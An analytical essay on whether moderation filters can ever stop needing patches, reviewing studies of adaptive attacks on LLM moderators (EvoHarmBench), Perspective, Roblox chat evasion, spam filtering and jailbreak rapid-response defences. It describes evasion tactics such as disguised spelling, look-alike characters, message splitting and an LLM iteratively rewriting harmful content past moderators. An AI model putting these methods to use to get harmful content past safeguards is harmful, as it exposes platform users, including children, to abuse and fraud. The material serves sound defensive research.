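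People who expect patching to continue can point to a more direct result. In June 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He drew on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no consistent list of axioms that a machine could write out can settle every question in arithmetic. Adding an axiom to settle one question always leaves others open, and Vassilev argues that adding guardrails to an AI system likewise always leaves some adversarial prompts that get through. A chatbot that refused every request would withstand every prompt, so the result can only apply to chatbots that are useful.

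The proof does not show how to find the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends that operators keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them, so that finding a new one eventually takes more resources than attackers have. On this view patching never ends, but most adversaries may give up, like the player who abandoned an insult when a cipher was the only option left. Adaptive tests are needed to judge whether a particular filter has reached that point, because the theorems establish that evasions exist but not how many attempts it takes to find one.

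## How language-model moderators fare when users keep rewriting

Researchers were attacking trained classifiers with rewritten messages well before language models were used for moderation. In early 2017 Google and its offshoot Jigsaw launched Perspective, a classifier that scored how "toxic" a comment was and had been trained on comments rated by panels of ten people. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine abusive comments from Perspective's website, with scores between 79% and 91%. They brought every score down to 20% or less with small misspellings and stray punctuation, although they could see only the model's scores. When they added "not" to the original comments, turning the insults into denials, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, so Perspective was evidently reacting to particular words. They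 wrote that training it on altered spellings might help, but that covering every variant of every word did not seem practical.

By December 2020 Perspective handled altered spelling much better than in 2017, though the comparison is rough because Hosseini and colleagues had used only nine comments and a different score. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short messages in 29 tests, some hateful and some innocent but similarly worded. Perspective caught between 68% and 89% of the hateful messages with altered spelling, depending on the kind of alteration. But it correctly passed only 3.8% of messages that denied a hateful idea, such as a statement that nobody in some group deserves to die. It also blocked more than four-fifths of the messages that quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it. Jigsaw had apparently fixed much of the spelling problem without teaching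 the classifier to understand negation.

HateCheck was also a static test, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledged, so it couldn't show how Perspective would fare against someone who kept trying. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found no significant improvement since the 2017 attack, but it studied negation, and the claim is harder to believe for spelling. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026 because, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, "AI capabilities have evolved" and fewer people now want a separate tool for this job.

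### An adversary that learns from each verdict

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is an adaptive test of the language models that are replacing such classifiers. The team, based at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese-language messages that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. Five professional moderators worked out what the messages meant and how the writers had disguised them. The messages covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion", advertising that steers people to contacts outside the platform.

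The researchers sorted the messages into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 messages with similar meanings and disguises. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp then played the adversary against each moderator, one cluster at a time. Each round had four steps.

1. DeepSeek rewrites every message in the cluster, following a single strategy.
2. The moderator blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. DeepSeek compares each rewrite with the original and scores, from 0 to 1, how well a person could still recognise the harmful meaning.
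4. DeepSeek reviews the verdicts, reasons and scores and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it does better.

A strategy's score is the average, over the cluster, of

(1 if the rewrite passes, 0 if the moderator blocks it) × readability

Suppose a cluster has four messages. A heavy disguise gets all four past the moderator, but each has a readability of only 0.25, so the strategy scores 0.25. A lighter disguise gets three through with a readability of 0.75 each, which gives 3 × 0.75 ÷ 4, or about 0.56. DeepSeek would keep the lighter disguise. The score takes the intended reader into account, because a rewrite that nobody can understand adds nothing to it.

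After 12 rounds, the researchers counted a rewrite as missed if the moderator passed it and it scored at least 0.5 for readability. They compared the result with a static test, in which the same moderators judged the 5,002 messages as users had written them.

| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Missed after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
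| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Rewriting roughly doubled the miss rate of every model. Most of the increase came in the early rounds, after which the miss rates levelled off. For some clusters of messages, the static test did not reveal this weakness. In one cluster that promoted gambling sites, the moderators caught every original message but missed 85.7% of the rewrites.

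The three American models did better than the four Chinese ones even though all the messages were in Chinese, so familiarity with the language probably does not explain the difference. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better still.

### Where stronger models helped

Jian and colleagues also tested three much smaller open models, each in its original form and with extra training. The six versions missed 91.2% of rewrites on average. The next table compares them with the seven leading models, category by category.

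| Missed after 12 rounds | Small models | Leading models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 95.3% | 62.5% | 46.8% |
| Gambling and fraud | 99.7% | 89.8% | 97.7% |
| Spam | 82.9% | 78.0% | 65.8% |
| Traffic diversion | 86.0% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Pornography | 93.4% | 91.7% | 78.9% |

The leading models were 33 percentage points better than the small ones on abuse, but at most 10 points better on any other category. This may be because a heavily disguised insult loses force, as Gillespie and Cunningham both expected, whereas a gambling site's contact details still work once the customer has deciphered them. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and other differences between the categories could explain the pattern.

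GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models on abuse but the worst on gambling and fraud, where it missed 97.7% of rewrites, compared with 71.2% for Gemini. An operator who chose a moderator by its overall score would not have noticed this weakness.

The extra training, called fine-tuning, was a kind of patch. The researchers trained the three small models further on 5,000 real messages from a moderation platform. The messages covered the same five categories as the test, and experts had labelled half of them harmful and half harmless.

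| Small model | Missed before fine-tuning | Missed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only one of the three models improved, and not by much. Most of its improvement came from pornography, where its miss rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, while it got slightly worse on spam and traffic diversion. This is discouraging for operators who hope that more labelled examples will be enough. However, the researchers trained the models once, on ordinary platform messages, and did not test repeated rounds of training on the rewrites that had just evaded them.

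### Could people still read the rewrites?

DeepSeek judged readability in the main test, so the researchers asked people to check a sample of 520 final rewrites, half of which DeepSeek had rated readable and half unreadable. The moderators had passed 438 of these. People judged that 356 of the 438, or 81%, still conveyed the harmful meaning.

The sample contains more rewrites that DeepSeek had rated unreadable than a random one would, but this hardly affects the 81%. People recognised the harm in 84% of the passed rewrites that DeepSeek had rated readable and in 77% of those it had rated unreadable, so its ratings evidently had little to do with what people could understand.

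The true miss rate for the seven leading models could be lower or higher than the 80.3% of rewrites that DeepSeek counted as missed. Jian and colleagues conclude that their miss rates are a conservative lower bound, because DeepSeek wrongly dismissed 128 rewrites that people could read and wrongly accepted only 44 that they couldn't. But they deliberately included many rewrites that DeepSeek had dismissed, so the difference between these counts is weaker evidence than it seems. If the same percentages hold for the seven leading models, people would confirm 84% of the misses that DeepSeek counted, which is about 67% of all rewrites. If every remaining rewrite had also passed the moderators, and people could read 77% of those, the total would be about 83%. Even 67% is far above the 38.4% that the models missed without rewriting.

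I am more doubtful that "readable" here means readable to someone who has not seen the original message. DeepSeek was given each original alongside its rewrite. The opening strategy required only disguises that a person who already knew the original would easily connect with it. The people in the check had to decide whether a rewrite still conveyed the original meaning, which suggests that they knew the original too. A customer on a shopping site has never seen it, and a disguise is easier to read once you know what it says. The original messages are better evidence, because users had reported them, so at least some readers had understood those disguises without help.

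The study also did not compare the models with human moderators. The models had to decide whether to remove a message without seeing the original, and they were instructed not to block on suspicion. That is harder than recognising a harmful meaning, and human moderators might have passed many of the rewrites too under the same conditions. It is therefore unclear how much of the 80.3% reflects poor reading by the models.

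### How much depended on the set-up

Every message in the collection had already got past a filter, and the researchers had used a language model to keep only those that showed signs of deliberate disguise. The 38.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models miss forbidden messages in general, since a random sample of those would include many blunt ones that any of the seven models would catch.

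The researchers also told the moderators to pass a message when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid disturbing ordinary users. They point out, correctly, that the moderators had the same instructions before and after the rewriting, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. But leniency probably caused more misses after the rewriting, because disguising a message makes clear evidence doubtful, and the moderators had been told to pass doubtful cases.

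A stricter instruction would presumably have caught more rewrites and blocked more innocent messages. EvoHarmBench contains no innocent messages, so it can't measure how many more would be blocked. Jian and colleagues say it is not a balanced test of moderation.

The choice of adversary mattered even more. The results changed completely when the researchers kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and replaced DeepSeek with two other models in turn.

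| Adversary | Missed by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| None (original messages) | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

Qwen3-32B completed all the rewriting but ended up less than three points above the original messages. GPT-5.5 did worse than the original messages, mostly because it refused, added warnings or wrote something harmless instead. Each replacement model also took over scoring readability, so stricter judging may explain part of the difference. Still, the 80.3% describes moderators facing one capable and willing adversary, and others could do much worse or better.

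Real users are stronger adversaries than DeepSeek in some ways and weaker in others. They invented the disguises in the original messages, so some of them are clearly good at evading filters. But few would try 12 versions of a message, and a platform can close their accounts, which never happened to DeepSeek. They also learn less from each failure, since DeepSeek got an explanation with every verdict, while a Roblox player saw only a row of hash marks.

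Hiding the verdicts would only partly protect a filter. The researchers took 1,000 rewrites that DeepSeek had developed against one moderator and showed them unchanged to another. GPT-5.5 missed 49% of those developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53% of those developed against Gemini. It had missed 31.7% of the original messages and 73.1% of the rewrites developed against itself. Very roughly, half of the increase in GPT-5.5's miss rate came from disguises that worked on language models in general, and the other half required feedback from GPT-5.5 itself.

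### What each side can claim from EvoHarmBench

People who think better understanding will end the need for patches can point to how the models ranked. Those that missed the fewest original messages generally also missed the fewest rewrites, and the small models did worst. On abuse, where the intended reader has to feel the insult, GPT-5.5 caught more than half of the rewrites, while the small models caught about one in twenty. Supporters of this view can add that their claim is about a filter that reads as well as a person. If people could read most of what got past these models, then the models don't yet read that well, and their failures don't refute the claim.

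Those who think filters will always need patches can point to the gap between the static and adaptive tests. Rewriting added 41 points to the miss rate of GPT-5.5, which had the best static score, and 45 points to that of GLM 5.1, which had the worst. A model can therefore improve on a fixed set of messages without becoming much harder to get past by repeated rewriting. This is the result they would expect from an adaptive test, at least for the models available at the time.

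I think the second argument better describes the situation in mid-2026, but that neither settles how a model that understood language much better would perform. Defenders of the claim that better understanding would be enough need an independent way to tell when a model understands well enough, or they could explain away every failure as poor understanding. Comparing the model with human moderators working under the same instructions would provide one, and the test would not be expensive.

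### What got through on Roblox

EvoHarmBench simulated persistent users, while Kaushik and Hasan observed real ones in their two million messages of Roblox chat. To find out what the filter had missed, they divided the chat into conversations of 50 messages, because a line that looks innocent alone may be unsafe in context. A language model flagged suspicious conversations, and the researchers read 440 of them. They found that 322 were unsafe and 118 were false alarms.

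Grooming, in which somebody wins a child's trust to exploit them, accounted for 54 of the confirmed conversations, bullying and harassment for 51, and threats and violence for 49. The rest included sexual content, hate speech, swearing, references to self-harm, requests for personal information and attempts to move the conversation to another app. These numbers don't show how common each harm is, because the researchers stopped reading each category once new conversations revealed no new patterns. Their language model also missed some unsafe conversations, so there must have been more on Roblox than the model found.

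Much of what the filter missed built up over several lines. In one conversation, two players went from friendly remarks to discussing an address and meeting that day, and Roblox masked only one message. A filter that judges each line separately will miss such an exchange, however well it interprets each one. In other cases the filter masked the offending word, but the surrounding lines made it easy to guess.

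Some of the labels are debatable. The researchers list "HELP IM DYING" as an example of self-harm, but in a game it may well come from a player whose character is losing a fight. They admit they may not have recognised some of the younger players' slang. A filter that matched these labels perfectly would not necessarily be a good one, because players would soon complain if it wrongly blocked their calls for help in a game.

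### How filtered players adapted

The researchers closely read the messages of 94 repeatedly filtered players and found six methods: splitting, restating a message, altered spelling, look-alike characters, code words and probing. Players tended to use different methods for different purposes. The code words all stood in for swearing, while players passing on a name or a number tended to restate it. One player complained in the chat that the filter kept masking the name of another app, then tried other versions of the name until readers could work it out. That player understood the filter as an obstacle and was learning from its verdicts, as DeepSeek did, but the player got no explanation of them.

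The researchers considered only players with at least seven masked messages. From these, they selected players across different games and from groups with higher and lower shares of masked messages, stopping when additional players revealed no new methods. This is a sensible way to find out which methods exist, but it excludes anyone who gave up after one or two masked messages.

In Roblox's experiments in 2025, warnings and short chat suspensions reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%. This is some evidence that a few players change their behaviour in response, but most of the filtered messages continue.

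Kaushik and Hasan conclude that "any improvement in moderation will be followed by users inventing new tactics". That may be true, but their recordings don't show it, because they saw players adapt to individual verdicts and did not compare players' behaviour before and after an improvement to the filter. A player who defeats the same filter twenty times in an afternoon shows that this filter is weak, but a better one might not fail.

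They suggest that fixed rules and regularly updated lists of slang might catch altered spellings faster and with less computing power, so language models could be used for grooming and other serious cases. They also recommend that the filter read whole conversations. Doing this for everyone might be too expensive, but a small number of players produced most of the masked messages, so Roblox could reserve the slower, more careful checks for them. Sharing records between games would stop a persistent offender from starting afresh in each one.

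### Roblox adds context and keeps its rules

In March 2026, after these recordings, Roblox described a new third layer in its filter that uses very large models, which can weigh more context than its small specialised ones. It said the small models "can't reason very well" and so had trouble with language that was still changing. Roblox reports that the combined system is better at detecting look-alike characters and more sophisticated evasions, which were among the weaknesses that Kaushik and Hasan had recorded.

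Roblox's figures are hard to compare with theirs. The company announced a twentyfold drop in missed messages, but only for those about personal information, and it didn't say what share it had missed before. That share could have fallen from 40% to 2% or from 2% to 0.1%, a difference that would matter to a parent. Roblox also didn't publish an adaptive test, so outsiders can't tell how long the improvement will last once players start probing the new filter.

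If a disguise makes a small model confidently wrong, the message never reaches a large model that might have understood it. EvoHarmBench suggests this could matter, because the small models it tested missed nearly all the rewritten abuse, while the leading models missed much less. However, Roblox's small models have specialised training and may do better than the general models tested there.

Roblox also kept its quickly updated rules, and it continually updates the examples it uses to train the small models. Better understanding has therefore supplemented the patches without replacing them. This doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which allows for updates about new events and new slang. But Roblox evidently does not expect the large models to work these out without help, and it concedes that "no system is ever perfect".

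### Meta gives more of the work to language models

The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that Meta said in March that its new tools, built on language models, "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". Meta would therefore rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. People would still review some content, but Meta listed work that was "better-suited to technology", according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, including "areas where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams.

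This is almost the reverse of Gillespie's view that people have to notice new forms of abuse before software can learn them. In EvoHarmBench, even the leading models missed nine in ten rewrites of gambling and fraud content, which is a reason to doubt Meta's confidence. But those models saw only the text of a message, while Meta can also use account records, which a scammer can't disguise by rewording an advertisement.

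*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI handled half of Meta's content review in June and that the company planned to raise that share by the end of the year. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that Meta's rules allow. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the remaining teams had only half their former staff. Meta responded with the same test averages as in June, on which the models beat human reviewers. Both accounts could be accurate, because the average over all languages can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

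The employees were complaining mostly about false alarms, the error that EvoHarmBench leaves out. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Facebook and Instagram users who lost their accounts by mistake and often could appeal only through more AI. If Meta responded by instructing its models to pass doubtful cases, much as Jian and colleagues instructed theirs, adversaries could evade the models more easily by creating doubt.

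## Whether repeated patching converges or becomes cheap

EvoHarmBench's small models gained almost nothing from one round of extra training on ordinary messages, but an operator would normally retrain a filter on the messages that had just evaded it, and repeat this after each new attack. This cycle might converge, meaning that each round leaves fewer new evasions to find. If adversaries found 64 kinds of evasion in the first month and 32 in the second, and the number kept halving each month, the operator would never need more than 128 patches.

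The cycle might also continue forever but take the operator very little work. If adversaries found ten new evasions every week and each took five minutes to patch, one employee could deal with them in under an hour. Convergence would refute the claim that patching never ends. If patching continued but took this little work, the claim would still be true, though most operators could stop worrying about it, provided that the messages that got through before each patch did little harm.

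### Attack, repair and attack again

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on more than 100,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, then ran three rounds of attack and repair on it. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that the classifier would pass but that would be offensive in a friendly chat with a stranger. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each, and they saw how the classifier had labeled each message. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers added harmless ones, retrained the classifier and let workers attack the new version.

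The share of workers' messages that got through fell from 74% in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third. Only about 1% of third-round messages contained a swear word, compared with 18% of the offensive messages that other workers wrote with no filter to beat. To get past the filter, workers relied more on negation, figures of speech and facts about the world, which make messages hardest to judge without understanding them.

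The researchers then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. One worker answered somebody who loved reading with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is rude only as a reply. The share of messages that got past the filter jumped to 77%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the workers' average score of 2.89 out of 5, because a 77% chance on each of two attempts should produce about 4.7. The score suggests a success rate nearer 35%, but even that is almost double the rate in the third round. Three repairs had made the filter much harder to beat with single messages but had done little to help it catch offensive replies in a conversation. It did better when the researchers trained a version that could read the conversation.

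On ordinary Wikipedia comments, three repairs reduced the share of offensive comments the filter missed from 18% to 14%, but they also lowered its precision from 85% to 71%. The filter was then wrongly blocking about two and a half times as many innocent comments as before. Attackers' success rate can therefore fall partly because the filter has become stricter.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, guarded against this by rewarding neither kind of mistake. Their 20 trained annotators tried to fool a hate speech classifier with both hateful entries that it would pass and harmless ones that it would block. Each of the four rounds produced about 10,000 entries. From the second round on, half the entries were copies of others, edited slightly to reverse the correct verdict, for example by changing the target of an attack from a group of people to the local council.

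| Round | Offensive messages passed (Dinan and colleagues) | Entries misjudged (Vidgen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% (replies in a conversation) | 27.7% |

The hate speech classifier improved quickly, but its progress then seems to have slowed. On a fixed set of test entries from the fourth round, training on the second round's entries raised its F1 score from about 61 to 75, while adding the third round's entries raised it only to 76. Its error rate also stopped falling, but Vidgen and colleagues reasonably point out that the classifier could have improved even so, because the annotators were getting better at their job and, from the third round, drew on material from real hateful websites.

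Progress was also uneven. In the last round, 18% of threats fooled the classifier, compared with 45% of entries that expressed hostility indirectly. The same classifier scored 95% on HateCheck, compared with 60% for the first version and 77% for Google's Perspective. HateCheck is not a fully independent test here, because the annotators had received a list of known weaknesses, some of which it also checks. Repeated patching had nearly eliminated the weaknesses HateCheck covers, but people looking for new ones still fooled the classifier more than a quarter of the time.

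### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Four rounds are too few to show what years of patching would do. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reached twenty rounds by using a smaller problem. Its model read one of ten paragraphs and decided whether a given sentence followed from it, which is a different task from filtering content. One paragraph was about the scientist Michael Faraday, and a worker fooled the model with the true statement that he had at least nine uncles and aunts.

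In each round, workers wrote 550 sentences and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model, if other workers agreed on the right answer. The researchers retrained the model on everything collected so far and released it for the next round, about a day later. For comparison, they trained another model on sentences that workers had written without a model to fool.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the better model. By the twentieth, the model trained on the attacks made 26% fewer errors on a separate test written by experts. Workers were also fooling it less often than at the start, but its progress was levelling off. It got 84.4% of the expert questions right, compared with 93.2% for people, so it still made more than twice as many mistakes. It was no better than before on other collections of questions. A filter's operator who eventually dealt with most evasions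 on one subject might therefore have to start again on the next.

A person trying to fool a reading test doesn't need to get a message to anybody, so the experiment leaves out the need to keep disguises readable. All three experiments also used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by today's standards, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a filter would perform in 2026. The common pattern of fast early gains followed by slower ones is more informative, but it comes from only three experiments, and only one of them lasted more than four rounds.

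A mathematical result gives reason to expect repeated patching to converge under some conditions. *Adversarial Robustness* (2021) considers a learner that proposes a rule, receives an example that the rule gets wrong, and proposes a better one. If the adversary keeps supplying the kind of mistakes the proof requires, the learner has a good chance of reaching a low error rate within a number of rounds that depends mainly on the complexity of the family of possible rules. Reaching an even lower error rate takes relatively few extra rounds.

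The complexity d is the largest number of messages that rules in the family can divide into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. For a filter that scores each message and blocks everything above a threshold, d is 1. Moving the threshold can block or permit any single message, but no threshold can block the lower-scoring of two messages while permitting the higher-scoring one. A family of rules that can express everything people mean by an insult would have a far larger d, and nobody knows how large.

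The theorem also assumes that the correct rule stays the same, but the right verdict on "lollipop" changed when the song came out. And it measures error over a fixed mix of messages. A filter could have a very low error rate on that mix and still fail on a rare wording, which an adversary would then use all the time.

### What happened to spam

Email providers have been repairing filters for much longer than any experiment has lasted. Statistical filters such as Graham's caught nearly all the spam in one person's inbox, but spammers soon learned to pad their messages with innocent words. Mike Hearn, who had spent four and a half years on Gmail's anti-abuse team, writes in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014) that Gmail began in 2004 with SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that Google quickly decided wasn't good enough.

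By his account, Gmail used patterns that searched for forbidden text only as a last resort. Spammers could easily avoid them by varying their wording, and one pattern blocked all mail from an Italian woman because the end of her first name and the start of her surname spelled "Viagra". Sharing lists of internet addresses that sent spam worked better, because spammers had to pay for new addresses.

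The filter that replaced SpamAssassin gave each sending domain (the part of an email address after the @) a reputation from 0 to 100. A domain had a reputation of 70 if Gmail judged that 30% of its mail was spam. Google later gave reputations to other features, such as the links in a message. If a link with a bad reputation arrived from an unknown address, the address also got a bad reputation, so spammers had to replace everything at once or lose what they had paid for.

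Links mattered because a spammer needs customers to reach a shop, however the message is worded. When filters blocked the links, spammers disguised them and asked readers to put them back together. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell. This is good evidence for the intended-reader argument, but spammers adapted again. They bought cheap domain names in bulk, and then put their pages on respectable blogging sites, whose reputations protected the pages.

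Much of the contest was about speed. The first reputation system took hours to update, so spammers could finish a campaign before it reacted. Google rebuilt it to update continuously, and Hearn thought even a three-minute delay would let spammers stay ahead of it. Filters face the same problem with code words, which they must learn while people are still using them, but this filter had to learn about senders and links.

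Google also raised the price spammers paid for 1,000 Gmail accounts from about $25 to roughly $100 by making it harder to open accounts automatically. If a spammer earns $20 per sale and makes 15 sales per million messages, the best response rate in Graham's essay, each message is worth $0.0003.

| Price of an account | Messages sent before closure | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cents | 500 | 15 cents | 12.5 cents |
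| 10 cents | 500 | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| 10 cents | 250 | 7.5 cents | −2.5 cents |

It would take both the higher price and the faster closure to make this spammer quit, but Google wouldn't have to understand the messages any better. This is an example of the cost condition, which explains how an operator can win without finding every evasion.

Around 2010, the pressure drove some spammers to break into accounts with stolen passwords and send spam to the owners' contacts. Google formed a new team, led by Hearn, and it declared victory in early 2013. The following year, he wrote that the spam war had arguably been won "for now, at least".

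Google's later figures suggest that Gmail still blocks nearly all spam, though spammers have not given up. In October 2023 Google said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If both figures are right, up to 15 million a day still got through, but Gmail has so many users that most of them would seldom see one. The percentage is Google's own, and the company can only count the spam that it or its users recognise.

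John Levine, who has long worked on fighting spam, said in July 2025 that people once wanted many ways to adjust their filters, but that filtering now works well enough to need about two buttons (quoted in Haverty, 2025, *Why is there (still) spam...?*). Spammers did keep finding new methods, but filters stop nearly all spam, so Scientific American was too gloomy when it introduced an extract from Brunton's *Spam*, a history of the subject, by saying that scientists had fought "a constantly losing battle". Spam filtering is better described as a cycle of patches that never converged but came to require little effort from people who read email. It remained expensive for Google, which needed specialised teams and systems spread around the world.

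### Judging the sender and not the text

Reputation is useful only if the filter knows who sent a message, and for a long time anyone could put a false sender address on an email. SPF and DKIM made this harder. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that receivers can check but nobody can produce without a secret key. Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, describes how a webmail provider used SPF and DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM, to attach reputations to the right domains.

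Neither side of the argument about language mentions this route. Rewriting a message, however many times, won't improve the sender's reputation or forge the signature. Cunningham expected external properties to become harder to check as AI improved, because forgers could keep adjusting their fakes. Digital signatures are an exception, because a forger gains nothing by getting close to the right signature.

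It is hard to tell how much of the success against spam came from checking senders. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Protection overview* describes a business email filter that checks the sender's reputation first, and says that this step stops most spam. But a filter that read the text might have caught much of the same spam. Hearn notes that networks of hijacked computers send enormous amounts of spam and that this spam is the easiest to filter, so counting messages exaggerates how much sender checks help with the difficult cases. Google's 99.9% figure covers all its defences together. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists internet addresses, domains, authentication and users' reports among the factors Gmail considers, but doesn't give their relative importance.

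In 2024 Google began requiring anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate them. These senders also had to let people unsubscribe with one click and keep their spam rate below 0.3%, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Google later reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication. The figure doesn't show that spam fell by 65%, because some of the drop must have come from honest companies that set up authentication, and spammers can authenticate mail from their own domains.

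Spammers also found ways around authentication. Mail from a large free email service has a valid signature and a good reputation, so they opened thousands of accounts there. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, three Google engineers, explain in *The War Against Spam* that the services made new users pass a visual puzzle meant to stop automated programs, so spammers paid people to solve the puzzles or tricked them into it. The engineers add that in a determined campaign, both the source and the content of spam could change hourly. Moving from words to senders made each new evasion more expensive but did not end the patch cycle.

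Sender reputation also depended on human understanding more than its name suggests. Gmail defined spam as whatever its users said was spam. When people pressed the "Report Spam" button, they had read the message and understood its purpose, and the system applied their judgement to the sender's other messages. Spam filtering is therefore weak evidence that filters can work without understanding. It shows that a filter can rely on the understanding of millions of readers, if enough of them receive similar messages and report them.

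That condition is harder to meet in a children's game. A spammer has to send thousands of messages, so reports from the first few recipients can protect the rest, but a player who insults one classmate may need to send only one. Toontown's players had spotless reputations when they spelled out passwords in furniture, and neither sender nor recipient would have reported the message. Reputation would help more against the small group of Roblox players whom the filter caught repeatedly, because the platform already has a record of their behavior.

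Hearn says that email spam filters rely heavily on hiding which features they check, and that this works well. Taylor and colleagues mention that sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked would help users find mistakes, but would also help spammers who send themselves test messages. Secrecy can remain useful for years if the operator keeps changing what the filter checks.

### Learning a family of attacks from one example

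An operator who can't block every evasion might still make each patch cover more of them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on jailbreaks, prompts that get an AI model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent. They argued that because attackers often broke new defences within hours, developers should put more effort into noticing attacks and repairing the damage quickly.

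The researchers chose six known methods of attack and gave the defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, which used the same method to ask for different forbidden things. The researchers trained an existing filter on these imitations and on harmless requests, and adjusted its threshold so that it would not simply block more requests of every kind.

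After one example of each method, further attacks using these methods succeeded 99.6% less often. The researchers also prepared an altered version of each method, new to the filter, to represent what attackers might try next. These attacks succeeded 93.6% less often. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full number of them.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to catch the attacks, in effect a sophisticated block list. With one example of each method, the patterns cut familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the retrained filter did. A filter that learns what an attack is doing can apparently recognise it in a new form better than one that matches pieces of text. This modestly supports the case for understanding, although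 the experiment was in patching.

A broad patch mainly increases the number of attempts an adversary needs. Suppose a method works 60% of the time, and after the patch an altered version works 4% of the time. The average number of attempts needed would rise from fewer than two to 25. Many people would give up, and a service that watched for repeated failures could close the account before an attempt succeeded. Someone with plenty of time and new accounts could still get through.

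The altered attacks in the experiment were fixed in advance, so nobody searched the repaired filter for remaining weaknesses. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who knew how the repairs worked might design attacks around them. In this respect the experiment shows less than the older ones, because Dinan's and Vidgen's attackers could respond to each new version.

The method also needs someone to notice the first successful attack. The researchers assumed that a service could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, perhaps by using a reviewer too slow or expensive to check every answer in time. Rapid repair would then build that reviewer's judgement into a fast filter. This makes sense when each failure does little harm, such as when a chatbot repeats a swear word. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm, because repair begins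 only after an attack has succeeded.

### When a patch is a sentence

Models that take a written policy as input might make repairs even simpler. Operators of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, can change the policy without new labelled examples or retraining. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, called Safety Reasoner, and says it can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches products with strict rules, then adjusts the rules as it learns what people do.

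Suppose children in a game start using "lollipop" as an insult after a new song. The operator of a block list can ban the word or allow it, but the operator of a policy-reading model can write that the word is an insult when it describes another player and harmless when it means a sweet. The model can then apply that rule to messages nobody at the company anticipated. If it understands the rule properly, this one patch replaces many list entries and blocks fewer innocent messages.

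But the model has to follow the new sentence accurately. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every one of them right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of messages, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy would be higher than these scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were five and the model judged each independently, it could score 46% by being right about 86% of the time on each. Even 86% accuracy would leave plenty of mistakes for an adversary to find.

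Changing a sentence in the policy can also affect cases it wasn't written for. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs, it also became more lenient towards hostile uses. An operator would have to test each new sentence on old messages before relying on it, which takes longer than writing it. If the operator added a sentence for every new code word, the policy would become a block list with explanations.

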